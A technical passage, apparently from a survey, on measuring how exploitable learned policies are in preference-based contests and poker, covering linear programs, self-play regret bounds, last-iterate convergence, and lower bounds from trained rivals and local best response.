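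- the balance condition for every state
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair, and all the x(s, a) sum to 1

The first line keeps every rival's margin at or below κ. The minimum is zero because a minimax winner exists, and the formula above converts the optimal x into that winner's action probabilities. Colaço Carr and colleagues reverse the signs and maximize the margin the policy can guarantee.

With |A| actions, the program has |S||A| + |S| + 1 variables and 2|S||A| + |S| + 1 constraints. The program for an ordinary reward problem with the same states and actions has |S| + 1 fewer variables and |S||A| fewer constraints. Both programs can therefore be solved in time polynomial in |S||A|.

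The naive approach treats each deterministic policy as one option in a matrix game and solves for the best mixture. This is correct because every occupancy measure is a mixture of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, but there are |A|^|S| such policies. For three rooms there are only 8, and the naive program is no larger than the one above. For a ring of 100 rooms there are about 10^30, while the program above has 301 variables and 501 constraints.

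Even the compact program can become too large to store, because it contains a margin for every pair of state-action pairs. With 10,000 state-action pairs, there are 100 million margins. Some judges have a structure that reduces the storage needed. In one of Colaço Carr and colleagues' robot tasks, the judge sorts every moment into one of three classes, according to whether height, speed or stability is dominant, and each class beats one of the others and loses to the other. In such a task, c depends only on the share of time that π spends in each class.

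Colaço Carr and colleagues call the polynomial running time surprising because contests are more general than reward problems. It is less surprising given earlier work on *stochastic games*, in which players' actions move a system between states. According to Altman (2008), equilibrium strategies in these games generally depend on the whole history, so researchers have looked for special cases with simpler solutions. *Zero-sum constrained stochastic games with independent state processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2005) studies a case in which each player controls a separate system and the costs depend on both. It includes limits on each player, such as a power budget in a wireless network, and also gives a linear program for the optimal policies. A Markov decision contest has the same separation, with the judge's margin in place of the costs. Because neither player can change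 the other's transitions, the balance conditions stay linear.

### Where exact computation stops

All these calculations need a complete list of states, the transition probabilities and the judge's margins. A robot usually has continuous positions and speeds, and its designers may have only a simulator that produces sample runs. Rounding does not help much, because a robot described by 17 numbers, each rounded to one of ten values, still has 10^17 states. Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore train an opponent to estimate the gap in their robot tasks with cyclic preferences.

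Research on card and board games gives the best evidence of how large a game can be evaluated exactly. Researchers usually measure a game's size by its number of *information sets*. An information set groups the situations that a player cannot tell apart, such as those that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards, and a policy needs one decision rule for each set. Unlike in Markov decision contests, the players act in a shared game, so these sizes are only a rough guide for contests.

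Representation matters as much here as it does for contests. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with 288 information sets but more than 10^86 deterministic strategies. A program that lists strategies would be far too large to solve, but a *sequence-form* program, which assigns variables to sequences of a player's own actions, grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

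A best response to a fixed strategy is easier to compute than a solution to the game. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard method, which works backward from the end of the game. At each final position, the program weights the payoff by the probability that the opponent and the cards lead there. At each of the responder's decisions, it keeps the action with the highest value, and at every other point it adds up the values of the branches. The method visits each state only once, but two-player limit Texas hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states. At three billion states per second, one pass would take about ten years.

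Johanson and colleagues made the calculation feasible by reorganizing it around public information, the bets and cards that both players can see. A player can hold up to 1,326 different hands in the same public situation, and the program can look up the opponent's action probabilities once for all of them. They estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. Sorting hands by strength made evaluating final positions 7.7 times faster, and treating equivalent suits as identical and running in parallel saved more time. They evaluated more than three dozen strategies in ten CPU-years total. Strategies with better worst-case performance did not always do better in tournaments.

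Bowling and colleagues later used this approach to check their near-optimal strategy for limit hold'em, which has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. They considered the game essentially solved if the strategy's exploitability was below one thousandth of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand. At that level, an opponent who played the exact best response for 12 hours a day over 70 years would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of not coming out ahead.

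Exact evaluation on this scale takes too much computation for routine use, so researchers training neural networks usually tested them on very small games or in matches against other programs. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software for five games of intermediate size. The largest is a version of the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves, with 27.3 million information sets and 29.3 billion states. An exact evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, because the software divides the opening moves among processors and generates payoffs as needed instead of storing them.

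This speed allowed Rudolph and colleagues to measure the exploitability of policies from 7,000 training runs. Specialized game-playing methods did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to increase its expected reward. The authors caution that they tested only five games, four of them rather similar, and that longer training or different settings might change the ranking.

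Later papers have used games of similar size. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reports exact exploitability in three games. The largest is a version of Liar's Dice with 52.4 million information sets. Rudolph and colleagues give 15.7 million for a game with the same description, so the count seems to depend on how a program represents the game.

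| Game | Information sets or decision points | Exact best response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6 million | Yes | Rudolph and colleagues |
| Liar's Dice, two dice with five faces | 52.4 million | Yes | Fan and Farina |
| Two-player limit hold'em | 3.19 × 10^14 | Yes, with great effort | Bowling and colleagues |
| Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game | At least 10^53 | No | Fan and Farina |
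| Two-player no-limit hold'em | About 10^160 | No | Timbers and colleagues |
| Go | About 10^170 | No | Timbers and colleagues |

The gap can also be computed exactly when the policy is a neural network. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes agents that learn a model of the game and use neural networks to choose actions. To evaluate an agent, the researchers query its network at every information set of the real game, store the resulting action probabilities, and compute the best response in the real game rather than in the learned model. The result is exact for the stored probabilities, and the amount of computation depends much more on the number of information sets than on the size of the network.

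For their largest games, Fan and Farina report only matches against other programs. In no-limit hold'em, their agent won an average of 0.033 big blinds per hand against a strong program called Slumbot over a million hands. That result gives no upper bound on the agent's exploitability, because a different opponent might beat it by a wide margin.

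## What self-play training guarantees about the gap

Self-play requires only comparisons between a policy's own runs, unlike exact calculation. Several self-play algorithms have a proven limit on the gap of the policy they produce. The proofs use a quantity called *regret*.

### Regret

Suppose a learner chooses a mixture p_t over n options in each of T rounds, and then sees a score z_t(i) for every option i. Its regret is the total score of the best single option, picked in hindsight, minus the learner's own total:

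Regret(T) = max over i of Σ z_t(i) − Σ z_t(p_t)

The sums run over the rounds, and z_t(p_t) is the average score of the mixture p_t. A learner is *no-regret* if Regret(T)/T tends to zero for any sequence of scores, even one an opponent picks to hurt the learner.

The standard example is an algorithm called Hedge. It starts with equal probabilities. After each round it multiplies the probability of each option by exp(η z_t(i)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The learning rate η controls how strongly it reacts. For scores between −1 and 1 and η no larger than 1, a bound that Colaço Carr and colleagues use becomes

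Regret(T) ≤ (log n)/η + ηT

The first term accounts for regret from starting without information, and the second for regret from updating too strongly. Choosing η = √(log n / T) balances them and gives a regret of at most 2√(T log n).

### One learner playing against itself

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in the 1990s that if two no-regret learners play each other in a zero-sum game, their average mixtures approach a solution. Swamy and colleagues proved in 2024 that a preference game needs only one learner, and used this result to build an algorithm called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO).

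In the two-player version, the players hold mixtures p_t and q_t. The first player's score for option i is M(i, q_t), and the second player's is −M(p_t, i). Swapping the two sides of a margin flips its sign, so the second score equals M(i, p_t), and both players get the same scores whenever p_t and q_t are the same. If the players start with the same mixture and use the same learning rule, including the same random draws if the rule is random, their mixtures will therefore be the same in every round. The second player is then always a copy of the first, so there is no need to run it. This saves the memory for a second model and avoids training two models against each other, which is often unstable.

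The remaining learner scores each option by its margin over the learner's own current mixture, z_t(i) = M(i, p_t). The sign flip helps again here. A mixture has a margin of zero over itself, so the learner's own total is zero and

Regret(T) = max over i of Σ M(i, p_t)

Let p̄ be the average of the T mixtures. Because the margin over a mixture is the average of the margins over its parts, the sum equals T × M(i, p̄). Dividing by T gives

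Regret(T)/T = max over i of M(i, p̄) = gap(p̄)

The average policy's gap equals the regret per round. Swamy and colleagues bound the error by 2·Regret(T)/T because they measure the duality gap, which is twice as large. With Hedge and three options, the average policy's gap is at most 2√(log 3 / T), a bound that falls to 0.05 after about 1,760 rounds.

This calculation assumes that the learner sees the margin of every option in every round. If it sees only one comparison per round, it can still estimate the scores without bias by dividing each observed result by the probability of choosing that option. Swamy and colleagues show that the error still shrinks roughly as 1/√T for a finite list of policies. They also prove a faster rate, roughly 1/T, when one policy beats all the others by at least Δ and no margin among the others exceeds Δ. But the bound with this faster rate grows in proportion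 to the number of policies, so it is little use even in a task as simple as the ring of 100 rooms.

### Hedged Policy Iteration

In a task with many steps, a learner can avoid listing whole policies by running a copy of Hedge at every decision point. The theoretical version of SPO has one copy for each possible history and scores an action by the expected margin of the finished trajectory. For runs of H steps with |A| actions, the average policy has a gap of at most 4H√(log|A| / T). This bound doesn't depend on the number of histories, but the algorithm still has to update the copy for every history.

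Hedged Policy Iteration, which Colaço Carr and colleagues introduced in 2026 for Markov decision contests, needs only one copy of Hedge per state. It starts with equal action probabilities and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the occupancy measure of the current policy and add it to a running average.
2. Compute c(s, a), the average margin of each state-action pair over a random moment of the current policy's behavior. Then compute Q(s, a), the expected sum of c over all steps, starting with action a in state s and following the current policy afterward.
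3. Multiply the probability of each action a in each state s by exp(ηQ(s, a)) and rescale.

After K iterations, the algorithm converts the average occupancy measure into a policy.

The sum in step 2 has infinitely many undiscounted terms. It converges because a policy earns zero on average against itself, so the expected value of c approaches zero as the starting state loses its influence. A constant τ limits how large the sum can get. For a given policy and starting state, each state has a total, which is the probability of being there minus the state's long-run share of time, added up over all steps. τ is a number, at least 1, that the sum of the absolute values of these totals never exceeds for any stationary policy or starting state. It is large when some policy takes a long time to approach its long-run share of time in each state.

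The proof of the bound compares the algorithm's policies with a fixed rival. Let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the current policy's own actions. If the rival has occupancy measure x′, its margin over the current policy is

Σ x′(s, a) · [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

This holds because Q(s, a) is c(s, a) plus the expected V of the next state, and the balance condition makes the V terms cancel. Within each state, the bracket is what Hedge would have gained by choosing a instead of following its own mixture. Adding it up over the iterations gives a regret, which the Hedge bound limits. The scores Q lie between −2M_max·τ and 2M_max·τ, where M_max is the largest margin, and the rival weights the states in the same way in every iteration. With the best choice of η, the result is

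gap ≤ 4 · M_max · τ · √(log|A| / K)

The number of states doesn't appear explicitly, but it can affect the bound through τ, since a larger environment can take longer to cross.

### Why the bound is rarely a usable certificate

With |A| = 4, M_max = 1 and τ = 10, reducing the bound to 0.05 takes (40/0.05)² × log 4, or about 890,000 iterations. Colaço Carr and colleagues ran their robot experiments for roughly 490 iterations.

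| τ | Iterations for a bound of 0.05 | Bound after 490 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,900 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 890,000 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 89 million | 21 |

The gap cannot exceed 1 when M_max = 1, so the last two bounds in the right-hand column are uninformative. SPO's bound has the same form, with run length in place of M_max·τ. Runs of 1,000 steps would need about 8.9 billion iterations.

Random restarts, the fix for environments that are not unichain, also affect τ. If the run restarts with probability δ at each step, the influence of the starting state fades at least as fast as (1 − δ)^t, so τ can be as small as 2/δ. A restart probability of 1 percent guarantees only τ = 200, which requires about 355 million iterations. More frequent restarts would lower τ but change the task more.

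The bound covers the worst case, so the true gap may be much smaller. Evaluating the bound also requires τ, which depends on how every possible policy moves through the environment. An engineer who knew that much about a small problem could compute the gap exactly with a linear program. In practice, the theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales, since halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

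### The average policy and the last iterate

Both bounds apply to the average policy, not the last iterate, whose gap can be very different. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner always switches to the option that beats its previous choice, so it plays rock, paper, scissors, rock and so on. Every iterate has a gap of 1, because some option always beats it. After three rounds, the average policy plays each option one third of the time and has a gap of 0. After a fourth round, the average is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which paper beats by 1/4. This is also the learner's regret per round, since paper would have scored +1, 0, −1 and +1 against its four choices.

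This learner is cruder than Hedge, but Hedge's policy doesn't converge either. In the three-option example with winner (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the options have margins of −0.03, 0.10 and −0.07 against the uniform policy. One Hedge update from uniform with η = 1 produces (0.32, 0.37, 0.31), which makes option 1 less likely even though the winner plays it half the time.

The same thing happens at every step. An update changes the KL divergence of the current policy p from the winner by

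log Σ p(i) · exp(η M(i, p)) − η M(winner, p)

The second term is zero because this winner ties with everything. The first term is never negative, because the margins M(i, p) average to zero under p and the exponential curves upward. So each update moves the policy farther from the winner unless all the margins are zero. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that a large class of no-regret algorithms fails to converge in the last iterate and can cycle or even behave chaotically.

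Using the average policy exactly as the theorem describes means saving every iterate and drawing one at random for each run. This is feasible when the policy is a small table but not when it is a large language model. Zhou and colleagues call it prohibitive because it requires storing and running all past models.

### How the algorithms produce a final policy

The practical version of SPO keeps a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100, and rewards each new trajectory with its average margin over the queue. It spreads this reward evenly over the trajectory's steps and passes it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. At the end, it returns the iterate that does best on validation data, rather than an average of the iterates.

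The theorem gives no guarantee about the gap of the best iterate. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, every iterate has a gap of 1, including the best. Choosing the best iterate also requires a score, such as a win rate against fixed rivals, and the iterate with the highest score may still have a large gap.

Colaço Carr and colleagues approximate the average by imitation. They save one trajectory per iteration, about 490 in total, then train the final network for 20 passes over the data to make the saved actions more likely. They prove that a policy that maximizes this objective exactly has the average occupancy measure, so the imitation step is justified if the saved data are representative and the network can fit them. In the eleven tasks with known rewards, they skip this step and use the last iterate.

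The imitation step complicates the comparison with SPO on the two tasks with cyclic preferences. Only Hedged Policy Iteration and its variant had this step, and the researchers chose the number of passes by testing on one of the two tasks. Part of the advantage over SPO may therefore come from averaging rather than from step-by-step feedback.

### A test with a known winner

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on the family of three-option problems described earlier, where a formula gives the exact winner. They trained a small neural network for 50 million steps and recorded how often it chose each option throughout training. These frequencies almost exactly matched the winner for a range of group sizes.

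The result supports the theorem because the frequencies describe the average policy. It doesn't show that the network played the winning mixture at any one time, which matters because the practical algorithm returns a single iterate. The test also used far more feedback than people could provide. It compared each choice with the previous 1,000, for a total of about 50 billion comparisons, all computed from the known margins.

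The baseline trained a policy on a reward model and typically converged to a corner, meaning it always chose the same option, as expected with a fixed reward. In the example with winner (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), option 2 has the highest average margin, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives it the highest reward. A policy that maximizes that reward always plays option 2 and has a gap of 0.2.

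The researchers updated the baseline's reward model after every 16 policy updates, using recent behavior. In theory, a reward model that keeps up with the policy should act much like SPO's feedback, but more frequent updates made training unstable. Less frequent updates, or a smaller bonus for random behavior, made the policy settle too early on an arbitrary option. The test is therefore good evidence against this way of training with a reward model, but it doesn't rule out that a more stable version could work.

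### Algorithms whose last iterate converges

Several recent algorithms guarantee that the final policy approaches a solution, without averaging the policies from training. They change the update so that the policy stops cycling.

Each iteration of *extragradient preference optimization*, from Zhou and colleagues, computes a tentative new policy from the margins over the current one, then returns to the current policy and updates it using the margins over the tentative one. The algorithm solves the penalized game, and with exact margins the KL divergence from the penalized solution shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ηβ)^t. This is *linear convergence*, meaning the error falls by a constant factor per iteration.

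Linear convergence can still be slow. With n possible responses, the theorem requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2n + 1). At β = 0.01, halving the bound on the divergence takes about 1,460 iterations for 10 responses and about 140 million for a million responses. Reaching a small gap in the ordinary game also requires choosing a small β in advance. The number of iterations then grows roughly as 1/ε, where ε is the target duality gap.

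Zhou and colleagues describe the method as robust to noise because noisy margins only add a constant to the error, but that constant can be very large. If there are 10 responses, β = 0.01, and each margin is an average of independent comparisons, getting the constant in their bound on the penalized duality gap below 0.05 takes about 140 million comparisons per response in every half-step. This is a worst-case figure, but it means the theorem guarantees little at realistic sample sizes.

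Their experiment with a language model of about two billion parameters reports win rates instead of gaps. The two best checkpoints of extragradient preference optimization beat the reference model 76.9 and 77.4 percent of the time. They also beat every checkpoint of the competing methods in the comparison. Since any rival's margin is a lower bound on the gap, these results show that some competitors had substantial gaps:

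| Competing method | Highest win rate against one of its checkpoints | Lower bound on that checkpoint's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | 57.9% | 0.16 |
| Nash-MD | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Magnetic preference optimization | 53.1% | 0.06 |

The table gives no upper bound on the gap for extragradient preference optimization, and it gives no lower bound above zero because no model in the comparison beat that method.

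*Optimistic multiplicative weights* is Hedge, except that it counts the most recent scores twice, as a forecast of the next ones. Chen and colleagues prove that, after a burn-in period, its last iterate converges linearly to a winner of the ordinary game, which has no penalty. The speed depends on the game. If the winner's smallest probability is ten times smaller and everything else stays the same, the guaranteed rate is a thousand times slower, and the bound on the burn-in period can be a million times longer.

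The theorem also requires a winner that gives every option a positive probability. The five-option table from Dudík and colleagues has no such winner, because the mixture of options 1, 2 and 3 beats both of the others. With an even number of options and randomly chosen margins, such a winner almost never exists. The condition is also implausible for language models, because they can produce many bad responses that any winner would give zero probability.

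Chen and colleagues generated most of the games in their experiments so that some mixtures would tie with every option. In games with 10 options, optimistic multiplicative weights converged linearly every time. Methods with a penalty of β = 0.001 stopped improving at a level that depended on β. With a uniform reference, that level can be an ordinary gap of up to 0.005. Optimistic multiplicative weights also did better than its competitors in games with 100 options when a neural network represented the policy. Three of the competitors, which solve an inner optimization problem in each iteration, failed to converge despite taking 3 to 10 times as long. The researchers lacked the resources to test optimistic multiplicative weights on a language model.

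Cai and colleagues cite a proof that this algorithm's last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly, so its rate has to depend on the game. They avoid this problem with a reduction that turns the average policy of one algorithm into the last iterate of another. The new algorithm plays the running average of the old algorithm's mixtures at every step, but the old algorithm needs feedback on its newest mixture. Margins are linear in the mixture, so that feedback can be recovered by subtraction. If an option has a margin of 0.10 over the average of the first nine mixtures and 0.12 over the average of the first ten, its margin over the tenth is 10 × 0.12 − 9 × 0.10 = 0.30.

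Applying the reduction to optimistic multiplicative weights gives an error of order (log d)/T after T rounds with d options, in every game and at every step. When players see only the payoffs of the options they choose, the error shrinks more slowly, at a rate of about (d/T)^(1/5). Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.05 with four options then takes about 13 million rounds. The subtraction adds to the difficulty because it multiplies any error in the measured margins by the number of rounds so far.

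Cai and colleagues also criticize guarantees that hold only for a final step chosen in advance, as when the user sets the penalty to suit the length of training. They point out that any no-regret algorithm can provide such a guarantee by switching to its average at the last step. Their own guarantee holds at every step, but each iterate is still an average of earlier mixtures, so using a neural network would require a way to represent that average.

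Convergence can be faster when preferences are nearly transitive. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure how far the preferences are from a sum of separate scores for the two outcomes. They prove that a mirror-descent algorithm for the penalized game converges linearly at a rate set by this distance. But the user has to know the distance to choose the step size that gives this rate, and the distance is hard to compute exactly when there are many outcomes.

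### Which assumptions fail with neural networks

The proofs for SPO and Hedged Policy Iteration treat every history or state as a separate learning problem. A neural network uses the same weights for all of them, so an update that improves its actions in one state can worsen them in another. Networks also only approximate the updates. Zhou and colleagues point out that when an algorithm defines each new policy as the solution to an inner problem, taking only a few gradient steps towards that solution leaves an error that can accumulate over the iterations. Their method avoids the inner problem, but their proof still assumes a separate parameter for every response.

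The feedback also differs from what the theory assumes. The proof for Hedged Policy Iteration uses exact, undiscounted sums of future margins and a finite number of actions. The robots have continuous actions, so log|A| is not finite. A network estimates the sums from samples, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a margin 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of its value. In the practical version of SPO, the trajectories in the queue come partly from older policies, so the current policy is no longer compared only with itself.

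Colaço Carr and colleagues found another problem in easy tasks with known rewards. Once recent policies were all nearly optimal, new ones could rarely beat them, and performance collapsed. Adding 100 samples from the first policy to the comparison set solved this. But a fixed opponent breaks the symmetry that the self-play proof relies on, and with cyclic preferences it could change which policy the training favors.

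Averaging can fail even with plenty of data. The proof for SPO assumes that the policy class contains every mixture of its policies, which is generally false for networks of a fixed size. The robot policies of Colaço Carr and colleagues draw each action from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. Suppose in some state half of the saved policies push a joint with force +1 and the other half with force −1. The normal distribution that best fits these actions is centered on 0, so the imitating policy will most often push with a force close to 0, which none of the saved policies did.

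For any sequence of policies, no matter how a network produced them, the gap of their true mixture still equals their regret per round, as long as swapping two outcomes flips the sign of the margin. But without the other assumptions, there is no useful upper bound on the regret. Measuring the regret directly requires finding the fixed rival that would have done best against the whole sequence, which is the best response to the mixture.

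## Estimating the gap by training an opponent

In a large task, nobody can compute the best response to a policy exactly, but an evaluator can train an opponent by reinforcement learning and report its margin over the policy as an estimate of the gap. Colaço Carr and colleagues used this method on their two robot tasks with cyclic preferences. The method comes from poker and other games with known payoffs, where researchers have tested it much more thoroughly.

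### Training a rival against a frozen policy

When the judge compares single moments, the evaluator takes four steps:

1. Freeze the policy π and run it many times. Store N state-action pairs from these runs, (t₁, b₁) to (t_N, b_N), to represent its occupancy measure.
2. Start a new agent in its own copy of the task. Whenever it takes action a in state s, reward it with the average margin of that pair over the stored pairs: ĉ(s, a) = (1/N) Σ M((s, a), (tᵢ, bᵢ)).
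3. Train the agent with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm until its reward stops rising or the budget runs out.
4. Freeze this rival too, run both policies again, and report the rival's average margin in the new runs.

The reward ĉ is a sampled version of c, the reward that gives the exact gap in small problems. The evaluator doesn't need the transition probabilities or the policy's weights. If the judge compares whole trajectories, the reward again comes only at the end of each run, and the rival may need memory.

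Training a rival is easier than self-play in one respect, because the opponent never changes. The reward is therefore fixed and ranks all rivals consistently, so cyclic preferences cannot make the training go in circles. The rival also doesn't need to randomize, since a finite contest always has a deterministic best response. It is therefore less limited by a network that draws actions from a normal distribution, which can be a poor fit for an average of many policies.

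### Why the result is a lower bound

Any rival's margin is a lower bound on the gap, so the trained rival ρ satisfies

M(ρ, π) ≤ gap(π)

This holds however the evaluator found ρ, even if a person wrote it by hand. Training with a poor discount factor or stopping too early can lower ρ's margin but cannot raise it above the gap.

In the ring of three rooms, the policy that waits only in room 1 has a gap of 1/16. If training produces a rival that waits in rooms 1 and 3, the evaluator reports 1/20, which is 80 percent of the gap. A rival that always moves gives an estimate of 0, and one that waits only in room 2 gives −1/16. All three estimates are lower bounds on the gap, but the last two are uninformative because a gap is never negative.

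The rival must belong to the set of rivals used to define the gap and see only what those rivals are allowed to see. It can know π completely, since a best response is by definition tailored to π. But it must not know in advance which random actions π will take in the run that the judge compares with the rival's.

The evaluator also has to score the rival on new runs. The average margin over those runs has expectation M(ρ, π), so the expected estimate is at most the gap. A score on the stored runs can be too high, because the rival may have learned to exploit chance patterns in them.

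A single estimate can still exceed the gap by luck. If the evaluator averages n independent pairs of new runs, and each pair gives a margin between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95 percent confidence that

gap(π) ≥ average margin − √(6/n)

The correction is about 0.08 for 1,000 pairs and 0.025 for 10,000.

A low score for the rival doesn't by itself show that π is hard to beat, because the rival's training may have failed. This also limits comparisons between policies. Suppose rivals reach a margin of 0.3 over policy A and 0.1 over policy B. A's gap is at least 0.3, but B's could be larger still. Showing that B is better requires an upper bound on B's gap.

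*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a poker agent that departs from equilibrium play to profit from a weak opponent, which makes the agent itself exploitable. Before playing a new strategy, the agent computes the exact best response to it and discards the strategy if the possible loss exceeds a budget. In Leduc hold'em, a simpler method with the same model of the opponent exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6. A trained rival could not replace the exact calculation, because a strategy that was too exploitable would pass whenever the rival failed to learn how to beat it.

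### The measurements on Reacher and Walker

Colaço Carr and colleagues ran both of their cyclic tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the first, Reacher, a policy controls a two-jointed arm. When comparing two moments, the judge prefers a fingertip farther from the center, with a weight of 0.3, and a first joint angled further counterclockwise, with a weight of 0.7. The angle preference is circular because the arm can always turn a little further. The margin is ±1 when the two criteria agree and ±0.4 when they conflict. An optimal policy traces a circle with the fingertip.

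The other task, Walker2d, uses a two-legged robot and the three-class judge described earlier, in which high beats fast, fast beats stable, and stable beats high. An optimal policy spends a third of its time in each class.

The researchers compared three algorithms: Hedged Policy Iteration, a variant called HPI-Clip, and SPO, which they abbreviate as SPPO. They trained each for a million steps with 10 random seeds. After every 200,000 steps, they sampled 100 trajectories from the policy that the algorithm would return at that point. They then trained a rival against this sample using *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. HPI-Clip uses the same limit.

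The rivals used the same settings as the PPO agents in the tasks with known rewards, including a network with two layers of 64 units and a discount factor of 0.99. Trajectories are 2,048 steps long by default, so 100 full-length ones contain about 205,000 steps. Discounting can make a rival weaker, but the lower bound remains valid.

The researchers summarized the results by plotting the estimated gaps upside down, so that higher is better, and measuring the area under each curve. On both tasks, the 95 percent confidence intervals for Hedged Policy Iteration and HPI-Clip lie entirely above the interval for SPO. The area depends on every check, so a large area can come from rapid early progress as well as from a small final gap. The researchers describe the area as a measure of learning efficiency. They also plotted trajectories to see whether the policies' behavior matched the estimates.

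The main uncertainty is whether the rivals were equally good against all three algorithms. If they fell further short of optimal play against the policies from Hedged Policy Iteration, its gaps would look too small and its advantage too large. Ten seeds reduce the effect of luck, but every rival used the same algorithm and settings, so the seeds don't remove any error these cause in all of them.

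The quality of the rival was a practical concern in choosing the robot. Colaço Carr and colleagues used Reacher instead of Ant, the four-legged robot used by Swamy and colleagues, because they found the gap estimates more reliable on Reacher. This is probably because a rival has to coordinate eight joints on Ant before it can exploit anything, but only two on Reacher. The choice was sensible, but it means that the results provide little evidence about robots that are hard to control.

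The researchers also chose the two environments partly because they run relatively fast. Checking each run five times, across three algorithms, 10 seeds and two tasks, requires training 300 rivals. If each rival trained for the standard million steps, the evaluation used 300 million steps, compared with 60 million for training the policies themselves. To limit computation, the researchers also chose the settings for the imitation step based on performance on Reacher after 400,000 steps instead of a full million.

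### Local best response in poker

Poker players win or lose chips, so evaluating poker programs requires no judge or preference margins, but any legal opponent again gives a lower bound on the gap. No-limit Texas hold'em is too large for computing an exact best response, so for years researchers could only compare programs by having them play each other.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, replaced the exact best response with a simple rule called *local best response*. The rule keeps a probability for each hand that the opponent could hold. After each of the opponent's actions, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the opponent's known strategy. It then compares its own options by assuming that both players will add no more money after its next bet. The value of raising by a is

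f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × (k + a)]

Here f is the probability that the opponent folds, w is the probability of winning if the opponent does not fold, and k is the amount needed to match the opponent's last bet. Suppose the pot is 10, k is 0, and the rule is evaluating a bet of 10. If f is 0.4 and w is 0.45, the bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1, and folding is worth 0. The rule takes the option with the highest value and repeats the calculation at its next turn.

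The rule uses the opponent's strategy but has no access to its cards, so it plays legal poker. One program chose its actions through a random procedure, so Lisý and Bowling estimated its action probabilities from 10 samples and drew the action it actually played from a separate sample. Otherwise, the rule could have exploited advance information about the program's random choices.

A program that always calls shows how much the result depends on the design of the rival. The ideal opponent waits for the last card and bets its whole stack of 200 big blinds if it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half of the hands and wins three quarters of those bets, so it earns about

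1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

Local best response earned nothing when Lisý and Bowling allowed it only to fold or call. Adding a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet raised its winnings to 34 big blinds per hand. It missed further winnings because it bet everything as soon as it became the favorite, before later cards could change the odds. When the researchers made it call in the first two rounds and bet only in the last two, it earned 49 big blinds per hand. The program it played against was equally weak in every test, but the lower bound on that weakness ranged from almost useless to almost exact, depending on which actions local best response could take in each round.

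Lisý and Bowling then tested programs from an annual computer poker competition. In matches between the best three programs of 2016, the winning margins were all below 0.024 big blinds per hand. To simplify the game, the competition programs use *card abstraction*, grouping similar hands and playing them the same way. Local best response beat all four programs the researchers tested by more than 3 big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75.

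The table gives the rule's winnings, in big blinds per hand, against Slumbot and Act1, the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. The last column is for a research program that distinguishes all hands but considers only a few bet sizes.

| Bets allowed to the rule | Rounds in which it may bet or fold | Slumbot | Act1 | Program without card abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | All | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
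| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Last two | 4.02 | 2.60 | −0.54 |
| 56 bet sizes | All | 0.76 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| 56 bet sizes | Last two | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

Apart from sampling error, every entry is a lower bound, so the largest number in each column is the most informative. For Slumbot, that number comes from the smaller set of bets. This is possible because a shortsighted rule, unlike an exact best response, can do worse with more options.

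The last column shows a failed search. With a few bet sizes, the rule lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although an exact best response with the same bet sizes would have won 0.09. An evaluator who saw only the loss might have concluded that the program was safe. With more bet sizes, the same rule won 2.40, because the program responded badly to bets that its training had not included.

The table does not establish Lisý and Bowling's claim that Act1 is the least exploitable program in their experiments. Act1's best bound is lower than Slumbot's, but the order reverses when the rule uses 56 bet sizes in every round, and a better opponent might reverse it again.

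### Learning the rival with search

Local best response depends on a rule of thumb from poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network and a longer search, so that the same method could evaluate players of different games. They call it *approximate best response*. At each decision, their rival runs many simulations of how the game might continue:

1. It samples the opponent's hidden cards, with probabilities that follow exactly from the opponent's strategy and past actions.
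2. It plays forward from there. It chooses its own moves by tree search, which explores promising moves more often, and takes the opponent's moves from the frozen policy.
3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates how much the rival will win from there.
4. After the last simulation, the rival chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

The network learns from the results of the games and from the moves the search selected. The method requires access to the opponent's action probabilities. If the evaluator can only watch the opponent act, a second network can learn to imitate it. Errors in the imitation make the rival weaker, but the rival's winnings against the real opponent remain a valid lower bound.

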